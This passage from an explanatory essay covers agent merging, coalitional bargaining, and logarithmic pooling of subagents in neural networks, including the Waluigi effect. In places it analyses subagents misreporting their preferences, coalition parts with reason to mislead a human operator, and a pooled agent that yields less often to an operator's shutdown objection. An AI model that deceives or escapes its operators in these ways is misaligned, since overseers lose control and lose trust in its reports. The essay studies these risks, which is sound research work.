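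They could toss a coin to decide who gets the cake, but Ngo sees two problems with this. Once the coin has landed, the loser gains nothing by keeping the agreement and has a strong incentive to withdraw. The merged agent also could not prefer the toss to both of its possible results, because an expected-utility maximiser never values a gamble more than the best result it could produce.

Alice and Bob would need an agent that prefers a gamble to either of its possible results. A commenter objected that some expected-utility maximisers like risk, but even these prefer the better result to the gamble. For example, if an agent's utility is the square of its money, an even chance of $0 or $2 has an expected utility of 2. The agent prefers this to a certain $1, which has a utility of 1, but not to a certain $2, which has a utility of 4.

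Dai had noticed the problem much earlier, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). He imagined one AI system that wants paperclips and another that wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes the item it wants, and 0 otherwise. A merged agent that added up their utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if the difference was tiny. If both systems knew the odds beforehand, the one with the less likely goal would refuse to merge. Both might accept a merged agent that chose between the goals by a fair coin flip, but an agent that is rational by the usual standard would not strictly prefer a coin flip to both of the options it chooses between. Dai concluded that two rational systems might agree to merge only into an "irrational" one, and that we may need a broader definition of rationality.

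### The case for weighted sums

One commenter on Ngo's essay replied that merging agents would want to reach the *Pareto frontier*, the set of results that allow no further Pareto improvement. They reach it by maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities. If we plot Alice's expected utility against Bob's for every plan the merged agent could follow, the region of possible results has no dents, because drawing lots between two plans can produce any point on the straight line between them. For any point on the region's outer edge, we can therefore draw a straight line that touches the region there without cutting through it. The slope of this line gives the weights that select the point.

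In Ngo's case the edge is a straight line, running from ten slices for Alice to ten for Bob, so no choice of weights picks out the middle. The commenter suggested that Alice and Bob toss a coin to decide which maximiser to build. The new agent doesn't have to prefer the toss, because they toss the coin before the agent exists. If the edge is curved, as the commenter expects for agents with more complicated tastes, Alice and Bob don't need a coin.

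Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, use a cake that is worth 30 whole and 20 by the half. Because the second half adds less than the first, a wide range of weights now leads to sharing:

| Weight on Alice | Every slice worth the same | Second half worth less |
|---|---|---|
| Below ⅓ | All to Bob | All to Bob |
| Between ⅓ and ½ | All to Bob | Half each |
| Exactly ½ | Indifferent | Half each |
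| Between ½ and ⅔ | All to Alice | Half each |
| Above ⅔ | All to Alice | All to Alice |

Another commenter thought Ngo hadn't taken linear tastes seriously. If every slice is worth the same to Alice, she should accept a deal that gives her slightly more than twice as much cake half the time and none otherwise. Suppose the merged agent receives 10 bags of flour a day. On half of all days, Alice's cakes need one bag each and Bob's need two, and on the other days the reverse is true. If the agent splits the flour equally, each person gets 5 cakes on days when theirs need one bag and 2.5 on days when they need two, or 3.75 on average. If it gives all the flour to the person whose cakes need less, each gets 10 cakes on half the days and none on the rest, or 5 on average. An agent that maximises the plain sum of their utilities will do this, and both gain on average.

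Ngo agreed, but said that the arrangement fails once bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. The merged agent has to find out how hard it is to supply Alice and Bob, and they can lie. He expected each to overstate the difficulty during bargaining. Under the flour rule they would gain by understating it instead, so neither version rewards honesty. The deal also gives them a reason to defect when they learn that they will get no more cake. Outsiders can distort it too. For instance, an ally of Alice could offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which might divert Bob's resources to buying food for her.

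Ngo compared two merging agents to a married couple. If each partner makes some decisions without consulting the other, their choices will sometimes clash and they will fall short of the Pareto frontier. They could reach it by making one partner a dictator who takes the other's wishes into account. But the dictator would have little reason to keep doing so, and the other partner would have been foolish to agree. So Ngo expects each to keep some power even if this is sometimes inefficient, much as countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition. Maximizing a weighted sum of the partners' utilities correctly describes the best deal for people who can enforce any deal, but Ngo is asking what people should do when some deals can't be enforced.

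### Building the successor together

Tim Freeman proposed a way to make such deals enforceable, which a commenter called secure joint construction. Agents A and B first negotiate a decision procedure. They then jointly monitor the construction of a new agent that runs the agreed code. Once both have confirmed that the code is right, they transfer their resources to the new agent and shut down. Neither original agent remains to back out of the deal, so the loser of a coin toss can't take back the cake.

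Someone who had followed the idea for years divided every conflict into bargaining, which is choosing a result on the Pareto frontier, and enforcement, which is reaching that result without cheating. He thought enforcement would be easy enough for AI systems but bargaining would be hard, and that the hardest part would be distinguishing it from extortion. In an earlier discussion, another participant asked for a worked example with two simple programs designed to seek agreement but unable to verify this by reading each other's code. The reply repeated the steps of negotiation and construction but didn't give such an example.

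Ngo accepted that joint construction would help if agents' code contained explicit utility functions, because the builders could then merge them. But if an agent is a neural network nobody can interpret, watching someone copy it reveals little about what it wants. One suggestion from earlier discussions was to use the networks as they are and train the new agent on a weighted average of their outputs, though the person who suggested this thought the parties would still have to look inside the networks to settle the weights.

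Even an explicit utility function may not be safe to merge. Suppose A claims that it deserves extra cake because it gets very angry without it. If this is a lie, A could alter itself to make it true and submit the altered version for inspection. Inspection would then confirm the claim, and A would benefit from having changed itself. Dai, who took part in the discussion, answered that the two sides could instead try to infer each other's real goals from their training histories or from simulations. Ngo doubted that this would work between equally capable systems, since greater intelligence helps with deception as well as with detecting it. He added that systems able to read each other's goals so well wouldn't need joint construction to verify them.

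Another reply was that AI systems might develop ways to reveal their internals to each other under controlled conditions. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies in place, because a spy could report that an apparent attack was a false alarm. It is reasonable to hope that AI systems could do something similar, and both sides would gain from it. But most of today's systems are the kind Ngo had in mind, whose goals nobody can read from their code.

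Dai also worried that if agents with explicit utility functions can merge and others can't, people and the AI systems that serve them may feel pressure to adopt simple goals before they know what they want. Ngo thought this fairly described the problem he hoped to solve, although he believed that what matters is how legible a goal is. Companies can merge partly because they come close to having a single legible goal, shareholder value. Strategic marriages could smoothly unite kingdoms, as in Spain, whether or not their subjects benefited, because each country's interests had been reduced to those of its royal family.

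### Dropping the independence axiom

Scott Garrabrant, whose work Ngo draws on, would let the merged agent care about fairness by giving up the independence axiom. *On The Independence Axiom* calls the other three axioms relatively uncontroversial and says that independence does enormous structural work. (Thornley's proposal depends on rejecting completeness, so that one has critics too.)

In Garrabrant's example, Alice and Bob are a married couple choosing where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and because his preference is stronger, they would choose Boston. Then Bob hears of a job in California that he would love and has an 80% chance of getting. They now plan to move to California if he gets it and to Atlanta rather than Boston if he doesn't, because Bob already gets his way in the more likely case. But the chance of California is the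 same whether the fallback is Atlanta or Boston, so the independence axiom requires the couple to prefer Boston as the fallback, just as they did before.

We can produce this reversal by multiplying the couple's expected utilities instead of adding them. Suppose Atlanta is worth 6 to Alice and 2 to Bob, Boston is worth 4 to Alice and 5 to Bob, and California is worth 4 to Alice and 10 to Bob.

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Sum | Product |
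|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 6 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Boston | 4 | 5 | 9 | 20 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 4.4 | 8.4 | 12.8 | 37.0 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 4 | 9 | 13 | 36 |

The sum favours Boston both times. The product favours Boston at first, but Atlanta once California is a possibility. Garrabrant's general definition takes a geometric average of expected utilities, which gives the same ranking as the product when two people are weighted equally.

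The product also solves Ngo's problem with the coin toss. If either Alice or Bob gets all ten slices, the product is 10 × 0 = 0. A fair toss for the whole cake gives each an expected 5 slices, so the product is 5 × 5 = 25. An agent that maximises this product strictly prefers the toss to either result, which no expected-utility maximiser could do.

If Bob fails to get the job, someone might try to exploit the couple by offering to switch them from Atlanta to Boston for a penny, on the theory that they have always preferred Boston. Garrabrant argues that they would refuse, because they made their plan as a fair bargain across all the ways the application could turn out, and they keep to it afterwards.

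Bob would still rather go to Boston, so the bargain depends on his keeping his word. One commenter argued that both would do better with insurance, under which they move to Boston if the job falls through and Bob compensates Alice. Garrabrant agreed that this would be best if they could compensate each other freely, but said he had chosen a big decision because people often can't do that for big decisions. Another commenter preferred to count "Atlanta after a failed application" as a different result from plain "Atlanta", which would let an ordinary utility function describe the couple's choices. This works, but the independence axiom no longer rules out much if we may redescribe results whenever a choice looks inconsistent.

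Another objection was that a couple has a decision rule but no preferences of its own. Garrabrant asked why Bob should then count as having preferences. He thinks people also treat their own different kinds of preference this way, so someone who lets one kind prevail on a big decision may owe the others something on the next.

### Bargaining over procedures

Ngo's own proposal, *coalitional agency*, goes further than changing the formula. He thinks agents who can't foresee every decision should bargain over a procedure for making decisions, and should choose one that is *incentive-compatible*, meaning that each participant does best by following it honestly. In cake-cutting, for example, one person cuts and the other chooses. If Alice cuts and doesn't know Bob's tastes, her safest option is to make two pieces she likes equally, because she then gets half of the cake's value to her whichever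 piece he takes. Bob does best by taking the piece he prefers. Neither needs to report a utility or trust the other.

Most decisions are not as simple as dividing a cake, and Ngo doesn't expect equally good procedures for all of them. He lists some simple candidates. Each part could have sole charge of one type of decision, a lottery could pick who decides, the parts could vote between two options, or one part could choose which other part to delegate to. Each procedure gives a part some control over decisions that nobody foresaw when making the bargain. However, the whole may have no easily described beliefs or goals. We can predict a utility maximiser by asking what serves its goal, but a set of procedures only turns the parts' wishes into decisions.

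To recover something like beliefs and goals, Ngo starts again from *active inference*, a neuroscience theory in which the brain constantly predicts its own inputs and a goal is a prediction so rigid that the organism changes the world to fit it. When parts of such a system disagree, the standard method averages their predictions, giving more weight to the confident ones. Ngo objects that a part can then gain by adjusting its predictions strategically. He would replace the average with a different mechanism for each of three tasks.

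The merged agent's beliefs would come from a prediction market among its parts. Suppose a contract pays 1 if it rains, and its price is 0.6. A part that puts the chance of rain at 80% buys the contract and expects to gain 0.2. A part that is wrong often enough runs out of money and stops affecting the price. Parts can specialise in the questions they know about, and any part that spots two inconsistent prices can profit by correcting them.

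Ngo prefers auctions for choosing actions. A part can profit from predicting any one aspect of a complicated plan, but it needs control of all the steps to make the plan happen. The parts would therefore bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect its reward. A part that expects a reward of 8 has no immediate reason to bid more than 8, because winning at a higher price would mean an expected loss. This discourages parts from exaggerating what their plans will achieve. A commenter noted that a part might still overbid to mislead the others if doing so would benefit it later.

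Neither mechanism works for values, since no later event shows which values were right. Ngo instead favours a vote by random ballot, which Toby Newberry and Toby Ord had proposed for weighing moral theories. It draws one vote at random and follows it, so an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose one part has 60% of the votes and another has 40%. Each values its own favourite at 10, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 7. They expect 6 and 4 if they vote for their favourites, but get 7 each if both vote for the compromise. Repeated deals like this would build up larger coalitions. But Ngo notes that random ballots don't protect against threats, because a part can start from an extreme position to win bigger concessions.

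Ngo conjectures that utility maximisers who bargained well over procedures would often arrive at something like this combination of markets, auctions and votes. He describes the work as vague and tentative, and no theorem supports it yet. One commenter thought the construction unnecessary, because an ordinary agent can choose to listen to others and act as their coalition would want. Ngo replied that we could also describe a company as a set of contracts between individuals, but we would miss things like the struggle over its personnel policy, which are easier to see when we study the company as a unit.

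### Influence for the better predictor

Ngo's best formal support comes from work on agents that merge despite having different beliefs, a case that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't fit. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice is 90% sure that the next cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, although neither cares about the colour. Splitting the cake gives each of them a utility of 20, and getting the whole cake is worth 30 to either. If a robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't do this, because the colour changes neither person's utility. It always leaves at least one of them expecting no more than 20.

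*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives the general rule. At each step, a Pareto-optimal agent uses each person's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that person. It multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability they had assigned to everything the agent has observed so far, so people who predicted better gain influence. If everybody has the same beliefs, the relative weights never shift and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

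Suppose two cakes arrive one after the other. A whole cake is worth 30 and half a cake is worth 20. Alice thinks each cake has a 60% chance of being red, Bob thinks each has a 40% chance, and they start with equal weights. After one red cake, the rule multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to red. This gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for Bob, so Alice has 60% of the influence. After a second red cake, the products are 0.18 and 0.08, and she has about 69%.

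| Colours seen so far | Alice's share | Bob's share | What happens to the latest cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 60% | 40% | Half each |
| Green | 40% | 60% | Half each |
| Red, red | 69% | 31% | All to Alice |
| One of each | 50% | 50% | Half each |
| Green, green | 31% | 69% | All to Bob |

The first cake is worth 20 to each of them whatever its colour. For the second, Alice expects 0.36 × 30 + 0.48 × 20 = 20.4, slightly more than the 20 from always sharing. Bob expects the same, given his own beliefs. The arithmetic resembles how a rational observer revises the probabilities of two theories, but here it changes how much each person's wishes count. Critch describes it as settling a bet. If the agent could offer Alice and Bob another bet that both would like, its plan is not yet Pareto-optimal.

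Ngo takes this as evidence that some kind of prediction market is the default result of bargaining over procedures. The theorem shows that people who disagree will want to bet their influence, but it assumes that the agent will carry out the plan afterwards, and that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch lists incentive compatibility among the problems he has not solved, since people may misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they would do without a deal. Critch and Russell add that such contracts help only if the parties remain willing to honour them once they know how the bets turned out, which is the same problem as with Ngo's coin toss.

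The plan also sets no minimum on either agent's influence. If the first ten cakes are all red, Alice has more than 98% of the influence. Bob agreed to this because he thought it very unlikely, but it leaves him with almost no say over anything else the merged agent does. So the plan that is best for both of them in advance can produce the dictator that Ngo wanted to avoid.

### Whether the parts keep their power

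A critic of Ngo's theory argued in a separate essay that coalitions are unstable for a more general reason. The parts could avoid bargaining by choosing a leader at random, and the whole would then be an ordinary utility maximiser. Ngo answered that a random leader is very far from the Pareto frontier. He is right if the second half of the cake is worth less than the first. For example, if half the cake is worth 20 to each part and the whole cake is worth 30, a random leader who takes it all gives each part an average of 15, while sharing gives each part 20. But in Ngo's own example every slice is worth the same, and both arrangements give each part an average of five slices, so the parts lose nothing by choosing a leader.

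The critic also expects evolution, training or design to turn parts into "gears", arguing that any selection strong enough to produce a capable agent will remove its parts' independence. A Portuguese man o' war, for example, is a colony of small organisms with different jobs, but they work together so closely that people mistake it for a single jellyfish. The critic points out that a basic chess engine has no subagents, and that the best systems trained by trial and error are not ten separate agents stuck together.

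Ngo argues in defence that separate parts make an agent more robust. One part may work out a clever plan but overlook something that another part notices, even if the second part can say only that such plans usually fail. Forcing both into one set of concepts tends to lose what one of them knew. He accepts that this matters less as planning improves, and that at the limit a coalition and a single maximiser behave alike, but he puts that limit well beyond what he would call superintelligence. He also admits that coalitions can collapse as democracies can, though he thinks that countries that become dictatorships tend to be overtaken by those that don't. Someone else replied that this pattern may be recent and temporary, since democracies became dominant only from the eighteenth century and may lose their advantage once AI can do most work. The critic later came to doubt that the standard Bayesian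 model is a complete theory of intelligence, but was still not convinced that coalitions should replace it.

If Ngo is right, the parts avoid conflict because each has a share of power that the others can't easily take away. Corrigibility would undermine this. If Alice gave up her slice of cake whenever Bob objected, he would soon have the whole cake, and she would have been better off not merging. Cutting and choosing works because she cuts and he picks first, and neither has to accept the other's correction. The parts of a coalition do need to be honest and keep their agreements, but Ngo tries to make honesty in each part's interest so that he doesn't have to rely on their character.

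People outside the coalition have no such share. If we gave an operator a tenth of the votes in a random ballot and every other part voted against shutdown, the agent would obey the operator's order to shut down one time in ten. It would be better to use the first of Ngo's simple procedures and put the operator in sole charge of shutdown. But the other parts would have the same reason to mislead the operator as the undivided agent that Soares and colleagues studied, and they could bargain with one another over how to do it.

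## Parts as probability distributions: when every part gains

Alice and Bob had reason to merge only if each expected to do better together than alone. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* defines a welfare gap that measures this gain for each part. Jan Kulveit has claimed that AI alignment lacks a good mathematical formalism for agents made of agents, and this paper offers a candidate. Lee, Kondor and Ngo presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

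### Goals as predictions

In this framework, an agent is a list of probabilities, one for each possible outcome. The idea comes from active inference, which treats a goal as a prediction, so an agent that likes cats gives a high probability to petting one. An agent acts by drawing an outcome at random according to these probabilities, so one that gives chocolate cake a probability of 0.9 bakes it nine times in ten.

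The agent's welfare is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome *o* that occurs, *Wᵢ(o)* = ln *Pᵢ(o)*. Welfare is never above zero, and it falls steeply for outcomes the agent considered unlikely. Lee, Kondor and Ngo chose the logarithm because developers train language models to maximise the log probability of their training text.

To combine several parts, they take a weighted average of the parts' welfare, the kind of sum that Harsanyi's theorem recommends, and convert the result back into probabilities. This gives the *logarithmic pool*:

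*P(o)* = (1/*Z*) · *P₁(o)*^β₁ · *P₂(o)*^β₂ · … · *Pₙ(o)*^βₙ

The weights β are zero or more and sum to one, and *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Most language models turn scores into probabilities in their last step, and adding scores from several components before that step amounts to logarithmic pooling. So the formula fits real networks, though this doesn't show that the components resemble agents.

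With this measure of welfare, the gap for part *i* is

Δᵢ = Σ *P(o)* ln *Pᵢ(o)* − Σ *Pᵢ(o)* ln *Pᵢ(o)*

where both sums run over all outcomes. If the gap is positive, the outcomes that the whole brings about suit the part better on average, by its own standard, than those it would bring about alone.

### A pool in which both parts gain

Suppose Alice and Bob each bake chocolate cake 90% of the time. Alice bakes lemon 9% of the time and carrot 1%, and Bob does the reverse. To pool their probabilities with equal weights, we take the square root of the product for each cake. This gives √(0.90 × 0.90) = 0.90 for chocolate and √(0.09 × 0.01) = 0.03 for each of the others. These add up to 0.96, so we divide each by 0.96 to make them sum to 1. The table also shows the *linear pool*, which is the ordinary average of Alice's and Bob's probabilities.

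| | Chocolate | Lemon | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Bob | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 |
| Linear pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Alice's expected welfare is about −0.358 alone and −0.318 in the logarithmic pool, so she gains 0.040 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Bob gains the same amount. Compared with Alice's own distribution, the pool moves 3.75 percentage points from lemon to chocolate, which raises her expected welfare by 0.086, and about 2.1 points from lemon to carrot, which lowers it by 0.047.

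Lee, Kondor and Ngo also write the gap in terms of entropy, *H*, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

Δᵢ = *H(Pᵢ)* − *H(P)* − KL(*P* ‖ *Pᵢ*)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the whole's distribution departs from the part's. It is never negative, so a part can gain only if the whole is less spread out than the part was alone. For Alice, the three terms are 0.358, 0.277 and 0.041. Alice and Bob gain because pooling strengthens what they agree on and mostly cancels their separate second choices.

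Joining looks better in this comparison than it might in another. If Alice could bake chocolate every time, her expected welfare would be −0.105, a gain of 0.252 without Bob's help. She can't do this in the framework, because an agent acts by drawing from its own list. One of the paper's proofs uses the fact that a part gains by pooling with a more extreme version of itself. So a positive gap may mean only that the whole is more decisive than the part, which is a weaker benefit than we would expect from cooperation.

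### Why two outcomes are not enough

If there are only two outcomes, parts with different probabilities can never all gain. Let *xᵢ* be the probability that part *i* gives to the first outcome and *x* the probability that the whole gives to it. The welfare gap then simplifies to

Δᵢ = (*x* − *xᵢ*) · ln(*xᵢ* / (1 − *xᵢ*))

The logarithm is positive if the part favours the first outcome and negative if it favours the second. Either way, the part gains only if the whole gives the part's favoured outcome a higher probability than the part does. But the whole's odds are a weighted geometric average of the parts' odds, so they always lie between the lowest and highest of them. The part whose probability is furthest from one half must therefore lose.

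Suppose Alice and Bob can bake only chocolate or lemon, and they bake chocolate 90% and 60% of the time. Pooling their distributions with equal weights gives chocolate a probability of 78.6%. Bob gains 0.075 and Alice loses 0.250. If Bob had baked chocolate only 20% of the time, the pooled probability would be 60%, and Alice would lose 0.659 and Bob 0.555.

This result depends on linking each part's welfare to its own probabilities. Lee, Kondor and Ngo show that if we define welfare separately from those probabilities, any number of parts can all gain, and two parts can both gain even with only two outcomes. Suppose Alice bakes chocolate cake 90% of the time but prefers lemon, while Bob bakes lemon cake 90% of the time but prefers chocolate. Their pool bakes each cake half the time, so each gets the cake they prefer 50% of the time instead of 10%. But an agent that mostly produces what it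 doesn't want doesn't fit the idea of a goal as a prediction, unless we think of it as acting out of habit.

The result also depends on how we count outcomes. If we treat lemon and carrot as a single outcome, "another cake", Alice and Bob have identical lists, 0.90 and 0.10. Their pool bakes chocolate 90% of the time, and neither gains. When we counted the cakes separately, the same two people baked chocolate 93.75% of the time and both gained. So we need a reason to divide the outcomes one way rather than another before we rely on a welfare gap.

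With three or more outcomes, it is always possible to find parts that can all gain, for any number of parts and any weights, as long as no part has all the weight. The paper constructs such parts by giving each one the same strong favourite and its own unlikely alternative, as with Alice and Bob. The parts in this result therefore already agree on nearly everything, much like the chefs in the restaurant.

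### Why averaging always fails

A linear pool has the same effect as picking a part at random and letting it decide. In the table, the chance of chocolate stays at 90%, while the chance of Alice's least favourite cake rises from 1% to 5%. Alice and Bob each lose 0.088.

The entropy formula shows why some part always loses in a linear pool unless all the parts are identical. A mixture of different distributions has higher entropy than its components do on average. So in the weighted average of the parts' gaps, the entropy terms add up to less than zero, and the divergence term can only lower the total. Since the average is negative, at least one part's gap is negative.

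The theorem applies to a random ballot without bargaining. It doesn't necessarily count against Ngo's ballot, because his parts could agree on a compromise before the draw, and a linear pool has no such stage.

### Parts that can never all gain

Changing the weights can't always end a conflict. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that for some sets of parts, every choice of positive weights leaves at least one part worse off. In their example, each part strongly favours a different outcome and considers all the other outcomes equally unlikely.

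For example, three cooks might each bake their own favourite cake 98% of the time and each of the other two cooks' favourites 1% of the time. A cook gains only if the whole bakes that cook's favourite more than 98% of the time. The whole can't do this for two different cakes, so at most one cook can gain.

All three lose. Suppose we give the first cook a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. The pool then bakes the first cook's favourite about 92.5% of the time, which is less than 98%, so even the dominant cook loses about 0.25. The other two lose about 4.3 each. This is similar to what Ngo said about a merger in which one partner dominates, except that here the dominant partner would also rather be alone.

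### Conflict inside a part

Even if all the parts gain, some of their own subparts may lose. Suppose Alice herself consists of two subparts with equal weights, one of which strongly dislikes carrot cake and one of which rather likes it:

| | Chocolate | Lemon | Carrot | Welfare gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subpart that dislikes carrot | 0.908 | 0.091 | 0.001 | −0.069 |
| Subpart that likes carrot | 0.826 | 0.083 | 0.092 | +0.251 |
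| Alice as a whole | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | +0.040 |

Pooling the two subparts gives Alice's original list, so replacing her with them, each with half her weight, leaves the pool with Bob unchanged. But the whole bakes carrot cake 3.1% of the time, and the subpart that dislikes carrot cake gives it a probability of only 0.1%. That subpart is worse off, although Alice and Bob both gain.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that any group whose members all gain can lose its unanimity in this way if we split a member into sufficiently opposed subparts. The same thing happens in ordinary life when somebody gains from joining a productive team but the part of them that wants to sleep does not. So we can't check for internal conflict at only one level, since a company whose departments all gain may still have unhappy employees.

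We can also split a part that gains into parts that all gain. Exact copies each gain as much as the original, and copies that differ from it very slightly still gain. But if we split a whole into near-copies of itself, their gains and losses cancel to a first approximation, except in a special case, so they can't all gain.

A further problem is that we can split any whole in endlessly many ways. The paper proves that any distribution without zeros is the logarithmic pool of as many different parts as we like. The pool that Alice and Bob form could also come from one part that doesn't care which cake it gets and another that bakes chocolate 99.8% of the time. The indifferent part then neither gains nor loses, while the other loses about 0.41. The whole behaves the same either way, so we can't tell from its behaviour whether its parts are in conflict. We first have to identify the parts, for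 example by looking inside the network.

### Small changes to the whole

If a whole can be split into parts that all strictly gain, so can every other whole with a close enough distribution. Suppose we want to change Alice and Bob's pool to 0.93 for chocolate, 0.04 for lemon and 0.03 for carrot. Lemon becomes 1.28 times as likely, so we multiply Alice's and Bob's probabilities for lemon by 1.28. We adjust the other cakes by their own ratios, then rescale each person's probabilities to sum to one. The adjusted probabilities pool to the new distribution. Alice now gains 0.057 and Bob 0.018.

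The theorem shows that unanimity survives small enough changes. But both parts have to change along with the whole, so the theorem doesn't cover a part that resists change. It also doesn't specify how small the change must be. We can work this out for Alice and Bob, but not for the unknown parts of a language model.

### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee, Kondor and Ngo apply their framework to the *Waluigi effect*, the observation that after developers train a language model to behave well, it can become easier to get the opposite behaviour from it, often through role-play. The name comes from Nintendo's games, in which Waluigi is the villainous counterpart of the friendly Luigi. In the paper, Luigi is a helpful persona and Waluigi a hostile one, and each is a part with its own distribution.

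Suppose training raises Luigi's weight by δ, leaves every part's distribution as it was and changes the whole only slightly. Call a part "opposed" if its log probabilities tend to be low where Luigi's are high, meaning that their covariance under the whole's distribution is negative. All other parts count as "aligned", including indifferent ones. Let *cᵢ* be part *i*'s covariance with Luigi, *s* the standard deviation of Luigi's own log probabilities, and ε the limit on how much the whole's log probabilities may change. If we leave out a small error term, the theorem says that

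Σ (weight added to opposed part *i*) · |*cᵢ*| ≥ δ*s*² − ε*s* − Σ (weight taken from aligned part *j*) · *cⱼ*

The first term on the right is the effect of strengthening Luigi. The second is the change the limit allows, and the third is the effect of weakening other aligned parts. Any remainder must be cancelled by adding weight to opposed parts.

For example, suppose Luigi gives a helpful reply 80% of the time, Waluigi does so 20% of the time, and a neutral part does so half the time. Their weights are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, so the whole is helpful about 57% of the time. Now training raises Luigi's weight to 0.4:

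| What happens to the other parts | Luigi | Waluigi | Neutral | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 57% |
| Only the neutral part loses weight | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 60% |
| The whole may not change at all | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 57% |

If the whole must behave exactly as before, Waluigi's weight must rise by as much as Luigi's. If the whole's behavior may change slightly, within a limit of ε = 0.03, Waluigi's weight must rise by at least about 0.056. With a looser limit, Waluigi's weight need not rise at all.

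The result also depends on which parts give up weight. Suppose another friendly part, Mario, has the same distribution as Luigi. Training could then move 0.1 of the weight from Mario to Luigi without changing the whole or Waluigi's weight.

The special case the paper emphasises doesn't work as stated. It assumes that Waluigi is the only opposed part and that no aligned part loses weight, and it concludes that Waluigi's weight must rise if the limit is tight. But the weights sum to one, so under these assumptions Luigi can gain weight only if Waluigi loses it, and no training step can satisfy all the conditions. The general inequality isn't affected, and it applies in the example above because the neutral part loses weight.

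The theorem shows that if training strengthens a friendly part and the whole stays the same, something has to cancel the effect. This explains less about the Waluigi effect than it first appears to, since developers usually want the whole to become more helpful. But they often limit how far fine-tuning can move a model, to preserve its abilities, and the paper shows that such a limit is roughly equivalent to ε. The paper also suggests that a stable agent will stay within the range where all its parts gain, but it doesn't show that training has to keep it there.

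Lee, Kondor and Ngo warn that their analysis is a theoretical baseline and doesn't identify a mechanism in any particular model. The parts need not correspond to identifiable circuits or personas, and "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are convenient names for components of a probability model.

They draw a practical suggestion, "Waluigi shattering", from the same mathematics. Developers would first bring out the hostile persona, Waluigi, and then suppress it, instead of only strengthening Luigi. Training can change the whole only in certain directions, and the largest possible reduction in bad outcomes is ε times a number that measures how well those directions match the bad outcomes. If this number starts at 0.3 and bringing out Waluigi adds a new, independent direction with a match of 0.4, the number becomes √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The largest possible reduction then rises from 0.3ε to 0.5ε.

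The comparison leaves out the step of bringing out the hostile persona, which might use up much of the permitted change or be dangerous in itself. Any new direction that matched the bad outcomes would help just as much, so the argument gives no special reason to use a hostile persona. The paper includes no experiment that tests the method.

### What the pool leaves out

Each part in this framework has a fixed distribution and a weight set from outside, so it makes no choices. This assumption is reasonable for network components whose scores are added together, but a subagent that makes its own choices could misreport its distribution.

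The logarithmic pool rewards this. If a part gives an outcome a probability of zero, the whole never produces it, so each part has a veto. The theorems mostly assume that no probability is exactly zero, but a part can get nearly the same effect with a very small one. Suppose Alice's true probabilities are 0.3 for chocolate, 0.6 for lemon and 0.1 for carrot, and Bob's are the same with lemon and carrot swapped. If both are honest, the whole bakes carrot 31% of the time. If Alice claims that her probability for carrot is only 0.001 and adds the difference to lemon, carrot falls to about 4%. Her expected welfare rises from −1.33 to −0.94, while Bob's falls from −1.33 to −1.67. (If Bob tells the matching lie about lemon, they bake chocolate 85% of the time, and both do slightly better than if they had been honest.)

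*Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) starts with an impossibility theorem about automated market makers, which are programs that set trading prices by a formula. It then translates the theorem into a statement about how open certain pools are to manipulation. These pools, which include logarithmic ones, give the same result whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling. The parts can use the pool to see whether they would gain from an honest merger, but they would still need something like Ngo's markets, auctions and votes to keep one another honest.

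The framework also doesn't model parts correcting one another. Alice and Bob both gain in the original example although neither can stop the other, and the paper defines unanimity without mentioning corrigibility. The nearest thing to deference in a pool is giving up weight. If Alice gives all her weight to Bob, the whole does what Bob would do alone. In this example, that is worse for both, since Alice loses 0.176 instead of gaining 0.040 and Bob's gain falls to zero.

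The calculation also leaves out time. It covers a single step, which for a language model means choosing the next piece of text. John promised not to veto anchovy now because David had promised not to veto pepperoni later, and a one-step pool can't represent that kind of agreement. Parts that all gain at one step may still conflict at the next, and a part may accept a loss now for the sake of a later gain.

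The calculation also leaves out people outside the whole. Suppose the probabilities in the first table stay the same, but the outcomes are now what each part does when an operator objects. Each part continues working 90% of the time. Otherwise, one usually shuts down and the other usually asks the operator for instructions. The pool continues working 93.75% of the time, so it gives way only 6.25% of the time, compared with 10% for each part alone. Both parts gain 0.040, as Alice and Bob did, but the operator has less control over the pool than over either part.

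## People in conflict with themselves

A pool of probabilities covers a single moment, but people often conflict with themselves over time. In the evening a person sets the alarm for six, then at six switches it off and goes back to sleep. If we treat the evening self and the morning self as parts of one agent, each has a goal and can undo what the other does.

### Why preferences reverse

In the standard economic model, each extra day of waiting reduces a reward's value by the same percentage, so a person's earlier and later selves agree about every plan. In an example from the lecture notes *Behavioural Decision Theory* (2013), someone who prefers 10 units of utility now to 15 next week must also prefer 10 units in 25 weeks to 15 in 26.

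Studies of animals and people suggest a different curve, according to Laibson (1996), in *Hyperbolic Discount Functions, Undersaving, and Savings Policy*. The curve is roughly hyperbolic:

value = amount / (1 + *k* × delay)

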